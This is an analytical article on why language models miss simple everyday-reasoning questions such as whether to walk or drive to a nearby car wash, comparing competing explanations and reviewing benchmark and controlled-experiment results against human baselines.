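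GPT-4.5 disappointed Sotala, the leading advocate of the view that models are missing an ability. He said that if larger models went back to generalizing better at the old rate, he would take seriously the idea that scale could lead to AGI. At first he was about 70% confident that reasoning models wouldn't change his conclusion. While trying to imagine in the comments how they might, he realized that a model could learn to check whether anything it had written was unrealistic or contradicted an earlier detail. He then cut his confidence to 30% at most and came to think that longer reasoning might fix nearly all of his examples.

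One commenter's test was whether the observations would hold after late 2025. The car wash question spread in February 2026, so new failures of this kind were still appearing, though often in small models or with reasoning switched off.

### A point on a rising trend

A more optimistic explanation is that models' everyday judgment is improving along with their other abilities but has further to go. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, acknowledges persistent limitations but sees an inflection point that has dramatically changed the timeline for AI's effects on society.

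The fullest argument comes from someone who began undecided, a researcher who writes as eggsyntax. eggsyntax (2024), in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, defines general reasoning as the ability to think carefully, step by step, and to do so in novel situations. Models seemed bad at this, and the post asks three questions about the weakness:

1. Is it real, or an illusion?
2. If it is real, will scaling (bigger models and more training) remove it?
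3. If scaling won't, can scaffolding and tools make up for it? These include software that plans the work or lets the model run code.

AGI is delayed only if all three answers are unfavorable. In that case, eggsyntax concludes, dangerous AGI is at least one significant breakthrough away, and forecasters shouldn't just extrapolate from current trends. An AI system that can't schedule a meeting is unlikely to be able to carry out a coup. If there is no fundamental obstacle, a forecast such as Leopold Aschenbrenner's, which has AI doing the work of an AI researcher by 2027, becomes much more plausible.

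A failure on an easy question is mainly evidence about whether the weakness is real, so it can't establish a delay by itself. If a delay requires three unfavorable answers, and someone thinks each is 60% likely given the ones before it, the chance of a delay is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. The post gave a 65% chance that the current architecture, with scaffolding and tools, would improve enough to do original AI research, though eggsyntax was not willing to bet on that number in either direction.

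In 2024 the evidence for a real weakness looked strong. Models did badly at planning how to rearrange stacks of colored blocks. When researchers replaced the puzzle's vocabulary to disguise it, even the largest models scored almost nothing, which suggested that they had been relying on familiar examples. eggsyntax noted that this test was flawed because the replacement words were used in ways that are unnatural in English, such as one object "feasting" another, and the versions with random strings of letters would have confused people too.

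Four months after the post, eggsyntax reported that o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, did much better on both the plain and the disguised puzzles. Eggsyntax wrote that this should make people think it significantly more likely that language models can reason in general. The improvement on the disguised puzzles is stronger evidence for this, because researchers had designed them to rule out the possibility that a better model had simply seen more examples. Looking back after 18 months, eggsyntax found that essentially all of the most compelling skeptical evidence had stopped holding for frontier models within those four months, but the best-known skeptics had barely changed their views.

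However, o1-preview was a reasoning model, not just a larger model, so someone who said in mid-2024 that AI needed a breakthrough could claim that reasoning models were it. In that case, the breakthrough came within months. A missing ability therefore doesn't imply a late date unless the forecaster also says how long the missing idea will take to find. The Effective Altruism Forum post gives little support for "many decades".

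According to eggsyntax, the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken think the problem may just be reliability. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 15-step task only 46% of the time (0.95 to the 15th power). If the error rate per step falls from 5% to 2.5%, the success rate rises to 68%, and at 1% it is 86%. Small improvements can therefore turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. This explains failures in long tasks better than it explains failures on the car wash question, which takes only two or three steps.

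If the trend view is right, everyday errors imply a lag in everyday judgment and have little bearing on when an automated coder will arrive. But the trend may not continue. *Do confident short timelines make sense?* asks what justifies the assumption that it will, and argues that a very strong mind takes many algorithmic ideas, which more of the same training need not provide. eggsyntax points out that skeptics have repeatedly named something models can't do, only for the next generation to do it. Marcus and the blogger Scott Alexander have argued about this pattern at length. But developers can train on a task once a critic has named it in public. Better evidence against the trend view would be error rates on new everyday questions that stay level over several releases while other scores rise.

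### Training that rewards what developers can check

At an event that the venture capital firm Sequoia held on April 20 (*AI Ascent 2026*, 2026), OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy asked how a state-of-the-art model can restructure a 100,000-line codebase or find unknown security holes and yet tell him to walk to the car wash (Karpathy, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, 2026). He answered that models do well where results are "verifiable" and "labs care".

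The first half of this answer refers to training with automatic scores. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, quotes Karpathy's three conditions for a task that a model can practice, all of which programming meets: the model must be able to restart the task, make many attempts efficiently, and have each attempt scored automatically.

The car wash question also meets these conditions once someone has written down the right answer. But nobody can write down the full range of everyday situations, and companies have had less commercial reason to try than they have with code. So the developers' priorities probably explain this error better than any difficulty in checking the answer. Karpathy gives a similar example from chess. He attributes much of the large improvement in chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the large amount of chess data that OpenAI added, though some people took it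 for general progress. He also says that developers have since patched the error of miscounting the letters in "strawberry".

The written summary of the talk puts the idea into a rough formula:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

The terms multiply, so if any of them is near zero, there is no spike. The formula deserves little weight beyond that, because Karpathy had an AI model write the summary and then read it over himself, and nobody has measured the four quantities.

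Earlier in April, Karpathy had argued that people who disagree about AI are often talking past each other because they use different products. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* describes his two groups. One has tried free ChatGPT or its voice mode and remembers the silly mistakes. The other uses the latest models, such as GPT-5.4 Thinking or Claude Opus 4.6, for professional work in programming, mathematics and research. Willison (2026) adds that the voice mode gives its knowledge cutoff as April 2024, so it probably runs on a GPT-4o-era model. An outdated model can't be the whole explanation, though, because Karpathy said at the Sequoia event that state-of-the-art models might also give the wrong answer.

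If this view is right, AI could take over coding and the parts of research that a program can score as early as the rapid forecasts predict, while still making mistakes that a child would notice. Karpathy doesn't make that forecast himself, and he says people need to stay involved as long as models remain this uneven.

One of his own examples also shows that code, like errands, can have hidden constraints. He had an agent build an app in which users signed in with a Google account and bought credits through the payment service Stripe. The agent matched purchases to users by email address. But people can use different addresses for the two services, so some customers might never have received the credits they had paid for. A test would catch this only if someone had thought to include a customer with two addresses, and training on checkable results helps only with problems that the checks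 cover.

Unlike Sotala, Karpathy sees no fundamental obstacle. He thinks developers can make almost everything checkable to some extent, for example by having a panel of models judge a piece of writing. The Decoder was more cautious, noting that OpenAI had released nothing concrete after rumors in 2025 of a "universal verifier" that would work in every domain. Two results would count against Karpathy's account. If everyday judgment improved as fast as programming without special effort by developers, the general trend would be the better explanation. If developers trained hard on everyday problems and the gains didn't extend to new ones, that would suggest a missing ability.

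### An answer that the question fails to draw out

Another of Sotala's chats about the sliding puzzle suggests a different reading. He first asked Claude how to find the shortest solution to such a puzzle, without giving it a particular board, and Claude named a suitable algorithm. When he then gave it the same board as before, it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution. With the story about the small child, Claude likewise had no trouble making the child younger once he told it to rewrite the text. He says models commonly can state the right method when asked but don't apply it unprompted.

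Some of the best evidence that models fail to use what they know comes from a post arguing that they lack something. If a model can state the relevant fact or method, and a small change in the prompt produces the right answer, then the model erred by not applying what it knew. Jo's experiment, in which instructions alone corrected most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, fits this. One of Sotala's commenters compared such failures to optical illusions, which people can learn to work around. Sotala replied that the failures seemed to him to lie at the core of how the models reason.

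If this explanation is right, the delay is short. A company can add a general instruction or a checking step to its product in weeks, and developers can train the habit into the next model. But the instruction mustn't give away the answer, as "think about where the car has to be" does. "List any unstated conditions before you answer" could apply to any question, and so could the self-check that Sotala thought of in the comments.

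A general instruction can also make a model find hidden constraints where there are none. A paired test can detect this by asking the same question with and without the constraint, for example about washing a car and then about buying a gift card at the same car wash. Selectivity is how much more often the model picks the constrained answer when the constraint applies than when it doesn't. A model that answers "drive" 95% of the time for the wash and 90% of the time for the gift card usually gets the original question right, but its selectivity is only five percentage points because it has mostly learned to answer "drive" to both.

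There is some evidence that a good setup isn't always enough. In *Opus 4.6's Simple Reasoning Errors in the Wild*, Fu (2026) describes paying for the top plans, giving the agents a memory of earlier work and having separate agents check the results. Within a week in March 2026, Fu still noticed one or possibly two serious reasoning errors that kept recurring. This is one user's experience, but such checks ought to catch many simple errors if the model can recognize them. A controlled experiment would be stronger evidence against the explanation if general prompts and checks made little difference on new questions. Experiments on whether models suppress knowledge they can otherwise produce are also relevant.

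### Whether a later success should count

In his post, Sotala regards the failures as strong evidence that AGI needs a breakthrough, but says that if future models pass all the same tests, this will be no evidence at all that they can reach AGI. These claims can't both be true of a single test, which affects how to interpret any retest.

Suppose someone starts with a 50% belief that AGI needs a breakthrough. If it does, a model fails a given easy question 90% of the time, and if it doesn't, 60% of the time. These rates are invented for the example. Bayes' rule gives:

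P(breakthrough needed | fail) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%

P(breakthrough needed | pass) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.05 / 0.25 = 20%

The pass has the larger effect, because a failure was fairly likely whether or not the belief is true. Failures happen 75% of the time and passes 25%, so the average belief after the test is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%, the same as before it. This average must always equal the starting belief, so if a failure raises the belief at all, a pass must lower it.

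Sotala's defense is that the later test differs from the original. He expected AI companies to read about his examples and perhaps fix them, which he thought would be trivial to do by training a model. A pass after such training is likely whether or not AGI needs a breakthrough. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a company has trained its model on the question, and that a model trained this way always passes. The chance of a pass is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 73% if AGI needs a breakthrough and 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 82% if it doesn't. A pass now lowers the belief that AGI needs a breakthrough only from 50% to 47%. A failure still raises it to 60%, because in this example only an untrained model can fail. So Sotala is nearly right about published questions, since a pass is weak evidence but a failure is as strong as it would be without the possibility of training.

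François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, said in a 2024 talk that companies routinely train their models to avoid a mistake once it becomes well known, but that a slightly different prompt can still bring it out, according to a comment under *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. He may be right about the models of that time, but we would need to test current models to know whether rewording still works on them.

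Viral failures have the opposite problem, because people share only the questions that models get wrong. Suppose a model misses 10% of everyday questions if AGI needs a breakthrough and 5% if it doesn't. Someone who tries 20 questions will find at least one failure 88% of the time in the first case and 64% in the second. After 200 questions, a failure is almost certain in both. When thousands of people are looking for failures, finding one is very little evidence about whether AGI needs a breakthrough. The useful number is how often the model fails on questions chosen in advance.

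A researcher can avoid both problems by waiting until the developer has trained the model and then writing new questions of the same kind as a known failure. The developer can't have patched these questions, and the researcher settles on the set before seeing any answers. A pass on one of them therefore has its full effect as evidence, which in the example lowers the belief from 50% to 20%. Several passes are weaker evidence than the same number of independent results, because a model that handles one errand is likely to handle a similar one.

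It is less clear how different a fresh item has to be. In a reply to Sotala, eggsyntax wrote that nobody seems to have a principled way to decide what is new to a model that has absorbed much of human knowledge. Changing the car wash to a tire shop may test little more than memory. eggsyntax favors randomized tests and later ran experiments in which models had to work out the rules of small invented scientific domains. eggsyntax reports that the models could do this up to some level of complexity, but not very reliably. This is some evidence that models can handle some novelty, though toy domains with clear rules are very different from everyday life.

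### What to expect from each test

The prompting explanation is the quickest to test, because it requires only one model and a set of new questions. Telling whether an ability is missing or still improving requires comparing several releases. Uneven training can look like either, depending on what the developers trained on, which companies rarely publish. The predictions below therefore describe tendencies, and a mixed result would suggest that more than one explanation applies.

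| Explanation | Fresh items | Paired tests | Prompting fixes | Real work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | Errors stay common from one release to the next, even after developers fix the published examples | Selectivity stays low, or training shifts both answers toward "drive" | Prompts help mainly when they supply the missing step | Similar errors appear in any unfamiliar situation, including research |
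| Rising trend | Errors become steadily rarer without targeted training | Selectivity rises with each release | Prompts matter less as models improve | Errors become rarer at about the same pace as on everyday questions |
| Uneven training | Errors stay common in neglected areas and fall quickly in areas where developers train | Selectivity is high in code and mathematics but low for errands | Prompts help somewhat, but training on the area helps more | Models do well where a program can score the result and worse at choosing goals or judging quality |
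| Failure to draw out the answer | The same model makes many errors in a quick mode and few in a careful one | Selectivity rises once the model looks for unstated conditions | A general prompt removes most errors without giving away the answer | Errors are rare in products with good instructions and checks |

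## Benchmarks of everyday questions, scored against people

Benchmarks can measure how often models get everyday questions wrong, which viral failures can't, and some also have a human baseline. The strongest models now score about as well as people on SimpleBench, the best-known text benchmark of this kind, but nearly 40 points below people on a new benchmark that uses pictures and video.

### The vegetables on the plate

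SimpleBench consists of multiple-choice questions that people with a high-school education should answer better than leading models. The questions cover space and time, social situations, and what the site calls "linguistic adversarial robustness", meaning trick questions. The benchmark's creator, the YouTuber Philip L, gives an example in *No, LLMs still can’t reason like humans. This simple test reveals why*. A one-armed man named Stephen puts a tomato, a potato and a carrot on a non-stick plate. He turns the plate upside down several times to look for marks on the other side, then counts the vegetables that remain on top, "and strictly not any fruit". The options are 3, 2, 1 and 0.

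The answer is 0, because the food falls off when the plate turns over. As with the car wash, the question leaves a physical fact unstated and draws attention to something else, in this case fruit, which can make readers wonder whether a tomato is a vegetable. In September 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally answered 2 or 1. Philip L thought this was because language models model language rather than reality, so they can't picture the plate as a person does. He also thought their scores could noticeably improve if they could check their reasoning steps before answering.

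According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the benchmark has 213 questions with six options each. The testers run a model five times on every question and report the average. Their prompt asks the model to think step by step and to "always pick the most realistic answer". This general hint doesn't give away any answer, but most chatbot users don't include one, so models may score higher on the benchmark than they would in ordinary use.

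Philip L keeps all but a few of the questions private. This doesn't rule out contamination, because testing a company's model usually means sending the questions to its servers. Developers can also train on similar trick questions.

On SimpleBench's leaderboard from late 2025, GPT-4o scored 17.8% and the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%. Random guessing would give 16.7%. A score below chance suggests that the wrong options mislead models, much as the short distance does in the car wash question.

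### From o1-preview to Claude Fable 5.1

Nine people scored 83.7% on average. In two years, the best models have gone from less than half that score to roughly matching it.

| Model | SimpleBench score | Difference from people, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024 version) | 27.5% | −56.2 |
| o1-preview | 41.7% | −42.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025 version) | 62.4% | −21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4% | −7.3 |
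| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 79.6% | −4.1 |
| Claude Fable | 81.9% | −1.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% | +2.9 |

The figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko, which lists it as the record that Claude Fable beat. The last row, which is less certain, comes from Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by a browser company that copied the leaderboard on September 8. Tabbit labels its figures unverified because it couldn't recheck the original, and SimpleBench's own introduction still lists Claude Fable as the top model. Tabbit's copy also has GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6%.

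Whichever model leads, the difference from people is too small to mean much. Claude Fable's deficit of 1.8 points is about four questions out of 213. A different set of 213 questions of the same kind would give a somewhat different score, and a standard formula estimates by how much:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of p = 0.819 on n = 213 questions, the margin is 5.2 points in either direction. Running the model five times reduces the effect of luck in each answer, but not the effect of luck in which questions are on the test.

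The human score is even less certain. Tabbit reports that the nine people each answered 25 random questions, for a total of 225 answers. Because people differ in ability, those answers tell us less than one answer each from 225 people would. Assuming the nine scores had a standard deviation of ten points, the margin of error would be almost eight points either way. The group also wasn't a random sample of adults, since the testers chose native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics. Opper, by contrast, asked 10,000 people the single car wash question.

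The comparison also depends on how motivated the people are. Before the nine-person baseline, Philip L gave all the questions he had at the time to a handful of people, who he acknowledged were more motivated and curious than average. They scored 92%, which would still put Claude Fable 5.1 five points behind. The results therefore support the claim that the best models do about as well as ordinary people on SimpleBench, but not that they do as well as people who are trying hard.

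A baseline of 83.7% also means the people missed about one question in six, so some of the questions may be too hard to count as common sense. When a model misses one of these, it may be making the same mistake as many people.

People and models can also have the same average score but make different mistakes. In *FriendBench* (2026), a different kind of test, people and models judged how well two people know each other. The best models matched the human raters' accuracy but answered "stranger" too often, while people's answers were balanced. People also did better when they could see the pair as well as hear them, whereas the models' top accuracy was 66.7% with or without the video. SimpleBench's averages can't show whether the questions that Claude Fable 5.1 still misses are hard for people or as easy as the plate question.

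### Choosing questions because models fail them

SimpleBench's questions were meant to be hard for the models of the time, so its scores are a poor guide to how often models fail in everyday use. Suppose someone writes 1,000 ordinary questions, a model gets 950 right, and the writer makes a benchmark out of the 50 it missed. If half of those misses were chance errors that the model wouldn't repeat, it would score about 50% on the benchmark despite answering 95% of ordinary questions correctly.

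The same example shows how selection can create the appearance of progress. The model got all 50 questions wrong when the writer chose them and about half right afterwards, though it had not changed. A new model with different weaknesses would also score higher on them, even if it were no better overall. This can explain an early jump in scores, but it does not explain well SimpleBench's long rise across several companies' models, most of them released well after the questions were written.

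Researchers can still use such a benchmark to show that a weakness exists and to compare models that weren't used to choose the questions. To estimate how often a model will give someone bad everyday advice, they would instead need questions sampled from what people ask, whether or not models find them hard.

Tang (2026) built *BrainBench* almost entirely from known weaknesses of language models. Tang collected failures from earlier research, online compilations and informal testing, sorted them into 20 categories, and wrote five questions for each. One category, implicit physical constraint, covers questions like the car wash question. In one, a boat needs repairs at a dock 100 meters along the shore, and the owner asks whether to walk or sail there.

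| Model | Correct answers | Questions right on every run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 80.3% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 69.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4, extended thinking | 74.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 27.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.7% | 24.0% |

The four Claude entries have similar scores, and GPT-5.4 scores 31 points higher than the older GPT-4o. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model, nearly matches the larger ones in average accuracy but is much less consistent. It answered only 58% of the questions correctly every time, so someone who asked it once could get a wrong answer to a question it often gets right.

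The models did worst on implicit physical constraints and wrong vantage points, averaging 40% in each category. Wrong vantage point questions involve observing something that isn't visible from where the observer stands. GPT-4o got every question in both categories wrong on every run. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the physical constraints, with 73%. At the other extreme, the models averaged 95% on questions about exponential growth. Tang thinks this may be because the training data contains many classic examples. Translating the questions into Chinese lowered the average by only 2.6 points, so English wording can't explain most of the errors.

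Extended thinking, a reasoning mode, added 3.0 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.3 for GPT-5.4. Tang found that it helped a lot in some categories and hurt in others, and calls this an "overthinking paradox". The evidence for this is weak. The paper's text describes ten runs per question, but its tables show 300 answers per model, or three per question. Each category has only 15 answers, so one answer changes its score by 6.7 points. Claude's apparent loss from thinking on physical-constraint questions amounts to one answer, and its largest gain, 33.3 points on social intent, amounts to five.

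The small overall gain is more informative. If most failures came from answering too quickly, a reasoning mode should have removed many of them, but it removed about one in eight of Claude Opus 4.6's errors. Tang still thinks the models know that a car has to be at the car wash and fail to use that knowledge. This may be right, but BrainBench didn't test it, because Tang gave the models no prompts that might have helped them use what they knew.

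BrainBench's most serious weakness is that Tang didn't measure a human baseline. Tang describes the questions as trivially easy for people but acknowledges that only a study with participants could measure the gap between people and models. Without a human baseline, some of the intended answers are open to doubt. One question asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider. The intended answer is to call, but many people would search on a phone with mobile data. On three of the 100 questions, no model ever gave the intended answer. Testing people on those three would help show whether the models share a blind spot or the answer key is flawed.

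### Plausibility in Turkish sentences

Some commonsense questions have no single right answer, so researchers have to study how judgments change with the situation. Karakaş (2026), in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, did this with ambiguous Turkish sentences. A typical one means "The bodyguard of the fashion model, who ran away from reporters, was very strong." In Turkish, the words for "who ran away from reporters" come before both nouns and can describe either person. World knowledge makes the fashion model the more likely reading, though a bodyguard could run away too.

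Karakaş wrote 40 such sentences. In half of them, the clause more plausibly described the main noun, here the bodyguard, and in the other half it more plausibly described the second noun. Separate ratings confirmed which reading people found more plausible. In the experiment, 102 native speakers had to choose quickly who the clause described, and 16 were excluded for responding unusually fast or slowly. The remaining 86 picked the main noun 65.2% of the time when plausibility favored it and 26.3% when plausibility favored the other noun, a difference of 38.9 points.

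For the models, Karakaş compared how likely each one found two short continuations of the sentence, each of which fitted only one reading:

s(y) = (1/k) × Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the sentence, y is a continuation of k tokens, and s(y) is its average log-probability per token. The continuation with the higher s counts as the model's choice. The share of choices for the main noun didn't change in a small Turkish GPT-2 model. It rose by 10 percentage points in a compact DeepSeek model adapted for Turkish, and fell by 20 in Qwen3-30B when it should have risen.

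Qwen3's result comes from only 20 sentences, and its drop of 20 points is the difference between nine choices out of ten and seven. None of the three shifts in choices differs reliably from zero. Qwen3's underlying preferences did move in the wrong direction by more than chance would easily explain, but this is evidence from one model and few sentences.

The paper's subtitle, "Humans Succeed, Large Language Models Do not", is broader than the results support. Karakaş acknowledges that the three models tested did not include the strongest ones for Turkish, and none was a frontier model. Also, only the people were asked a direct question. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable. Its design is more useful, because a model that always favored the same noun would show no shift. Paired tests of the car wash question use the same principle.

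### Pictures and video

The largest current gap between models and people is in judgments about what people see. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on 522 questions, 288 about images and 234 about silent video clips. One question is whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars, and another is why someone stops running after a bus. The models answer in their own words, and another model, Claude Opus 5, checks each answer against a list of required points. Judge models from two other companies agreed with Claude Opus 5 more than 95% of the time.

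Twenty human annotators scored 93.1%, and the best of the 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, which helped create the benchmark, has since listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4%, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Argon's lead over Astra could therefore be chance, but the 38-point gap between Argon and people is too large to be.

As with Li and colleagues' scenarios, the selection of questions favors people. Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and reviewers kept the 15% that passed three rounds of checks, which required unanimous agreement on the answer. This probably raises the human score, but it's unlikely to explain most of the gap, since the annotators scored 85.7% even on the 63 questions where they felt unsure of their answer.

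Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53% to errors of perception, such as misjudging which way someone is facing or how big something is. Another 41% were errors of latent inference, about things the picture implies but doesn't show, such as a motive or an earlier event. Only 5% were errors of reasoning, in which the model had the facts right but drew the wrong conclusion.

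Perception is the largest cause of errors, but only by a small margin, and the low figure for reasoning is easy to misread. Latent inference is the category closest to the car wash question, since both require the model to supply something unstated. If Astra's errors had the same mix as the whole sample and perfect vision fixed every perception error, its score would rise from 53.6% to about 78%, still 15 points below people. That is an upper estimate, because a model that sees everything correctly can still make the wrong inference.

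Models do better with software that lets them take many steps and examine the image again. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5's score on a subset of 388 questions rose from 30.8% to 51.3%. GPT-6 Astra reached 59.3% in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. Across the four combinations of model and software, failures fell from 944 to 759, mostly because the models noticed more or identified things better. Mistakes about depth hardly changed, falling from 102 to 101. Testing a model alone therefore understates what a full product can do, but even the best product scores far below people.

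When the testers raised Astra's reasoning effort from high to the next level, its score on questions about what happened before a scene fell by 14 points. The benchmark averages about 47 questions per subdomain, so the drop is about seven answers and may be partly chance. Higher effort improved Astra's results in most other subdomains.

### Whether the scores rise with general capability

Correlating models' commonsense scores with a broad measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index would be the most direct way to check whether everyday judgment improves along with other abilities, but a high correlation would be hard to interpret. Newer models usually do better on almost every test, so any two scores tend to rise together, even if developers trained for each separately. It is more informative to check how models that are strong on one kind of test do on the other.

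Scores on SimpleBench's leaderboard from late 2025 clearly trend upward, with many exceptions. OpenAI's scores rose from 41.7% for o1-preview to 53.1% for o3 and 56.7% for GPT-5. But GPT-5.1 scored 53.2%, and GPT-4o scored seven points lower than the older GPT-4 Turbo. SimpleBench suggests that OpenAI optimized GPT-4o for uses such as mathematics and coding, and that this weakened its broader reasoning. This is a guess, but it fits the view that uneven training causes the errors.

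GPT-OSS 120B, a model anyone can download, is a stronger exception. Karakaş reports that it came first among 27 open models on TurkBench, a broad Turkish benchmark. On SimpleBench it scored 22.1%, only slightly above guessing. Doing well on a wide range of ordinary tests evidently doesn't guarantee a good score on questions designed to mislead.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* reports similarly mixed results. Guo and colleagues conclude that current scaling has brought limited progress on this ability, mostly on the evidence that extra reasoning and tools don't close the gap. Their results for successive models look more encouraging. Claude Opus rose from 23.5% in version 4.8 to 30.5% in version 5 and 44.6% in version 5.5, and Meta's Muse Spark rose from 24.5% in version 1.2 to 37.4% in version 1.3. However, OpenAI's small Luna model stayed at about 21% from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.

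Models that are nearly tied on SimpleBench can be far apart on the visual questions.

| Model | SimpleBench, per Tabbit | *Humanity's Sixth Sense* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% | 40.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6% | 53.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 41.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% | 34.5% |
| People | 83.7% | 93.1% |

The four models' scores fall within five points of each other on SimpleBench but span 19 points on the visual test. Everyday judgment therefore takes at least partly separate skills with text and with pictures, and a model can match people with one but be far behind them with the other.

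The gap between software skill and visual judgment is even wider. Scale Labs lists Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a test of long software tasks, but it scored 30.5% on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* without tools. Weak visual judgment is therefore little reason to expect a delay in automated coding, which rarely requires judging a scene. It matters more for broad definitions of AGI, because some jobs involve watching people and working out what they intend.

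## Controlled experiments on the car wash question

Researchers have run controlled experiments to learn why a model tells someone to walk to a car wash, which benchmark averages can't show. They have repeated the question many times, varied the distance, removed the hidden constraint and changed the instructions. Their results show that a right answer can come from a general bias toward caution, and that several strong models do about as well as people even when the scoring corrects for this. The studies disagree on whether better prompts remove the remaining errors.

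### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* describes the largest test of the original question. In February 2026 his company, Opper, which sells access to many language models through one service, sent the question to 53 of them. Each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason, with no other instructions and the provider's default settings. On a single run, 11 models chose to drive. Opper then asked each model ten more times, and only five chose to drive every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. GPT-5 chose to drive seven times, and 33 models never did.

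The models' average accuracy hardly changed with repetition, although Wunderlich writes that the results got worse. The models answered correctly in 106 of 530 repeated runs, or 20%, compared with 21% on the single run. The results looked worse because the standard was stricter, requiring ten right answers out of ten. A model that is right half the time would meet that standard only about once in a thousand attempts. Even ten out of ten leaves some doubt, because a model with a true success rate of 74% would manage it about one time in 20.

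The five reliable models included Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model from an older generation that was always right, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times out of ten. Some right answers also came with bad reasoning, and a score based only on the choice counts them as successes. In the single run, Perplexity's Sonar model chose to drive because, it argued, walking burns calories and producing the extra food pollutes more than a 50-meter drive. It gave the same argument in the ten later runs but chose to walk every time.

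Opper also had the survey company Rapidata put the same two options to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose to drive. Seven of the 53 models did better. Rapidata says it places short surveys in mobile apps, where users can answer one instead of watching an advertisement and gain nothing from getting it right. Some probably tapped a button without reading the question. If everyone who read it chose to drive and everyone else tapped at random, 57% didn't read it. The true share is unknown, but the 71.5% clearly measures what people do when they have little reason to pay attention. The trained raters whom Li and colleagues paid $35 an hour to judge similar scenarios picked the constrained answer 96.5% of the time, though that score is somewhat optimistic.

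Some of the people who chose to walk may have reasonably assumed that nobody would ask unless walking were an option, perhaps because the car was already at the car wash. The question doesn't say where the car is. This ambiguity explains the models' errors less well. In one part of his first study, Jo told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was at home and that her 2022 Honda Civic was parked in the driveway. The model answered correctly in only six of 20 runs.

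Still, the car wash question may be less clear than it looks. Li and colleagues list the scenarios that failed their checks with human raters, and one has the same label as the car wash scenario in their earlier set. They don't report which version failed, so the raters may have disagreed only about the version with a trip to buy a gift card.

### How distance and purpose combine

For their most precise measurements, Li and colleagues used seven open models, which they could run on their own computers and whose probabilities they could therefore read directly. After the question they added the word "Final:" and calculated

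s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

where each p is the probability that the model gives to that word as its answer. A positive s means that the model prefers walking. At s = 2.2, for example, walking is about nine times as likely as driving. The models wrote nothing, so s measures their immediate inclination without any written reasoning.

The researchers asked about car washes at 14 distances, from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. They then asked about a coffee shop at the same distances, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is close. If the need to bring the car settled the matter, s would stay below zero for the car wash at every distance. In most models it didn't. For both destinations s fell in much the same way as the distance grew, and the car wash curve was lower by a roughly constant amount:

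s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

Here d is the distance and δ is the effect of the hidden constraint; δ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1 across the models. The shortest distance at which Qwen3-32B preferred driving, for example, was 5 kilometers for the coffee shop and 2 kilometers for the car wash. The purpose of the trip affected its answer only as one influence added to that of the distance.

Six of the seven models preferred walking in all six wordings of the question at about 100 meters. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving, but it only slightly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 meters away (s = 0.9), so a modest shift of −2.5 was enough to reverse its preference. In Opper's test, which required a reason with each choice, the same model was right only once in ten runs, so whether it seems to understand the question depends on how the tester asks.

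People may show this pattern too. Li and colleagues didn't ask them about the same range of distances, but the Rapidata result suggests that a short distance also sways people. A large enough shift in a model's preference also works as well in practice as a strict rule. When the researchers varied the price of a cheaper business that couldn't do the job, five of six models picked the right business at every price, although the price still affected how strongly they preferred it.

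### From one question to 500

To see how common such errors are, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts about shopping, travel, work and other everyday matters and ran each one ten times on 14 models. In 142 of the prompts, a hidden constraint ruled out the tempting answer. The models got 84.2% of these right on average, with scores ranging from 70.6% for GPT-OSS-120B to 93.5% for Kimi K2.5.

The best evidence that the tempting detail causes errors comes from 19 scenarios that the researchers wrote in three versions, with the detail strongest in the first and weakest in the third. In the car wash scenario, the car wash was 50 meters away in the first version, a ten-minute walk away in the second and about two miles away in the third. Across the 19 scenarios, accuracy rose from 70.0% in the first version to 76.1% in the second and 84.3% in the third.

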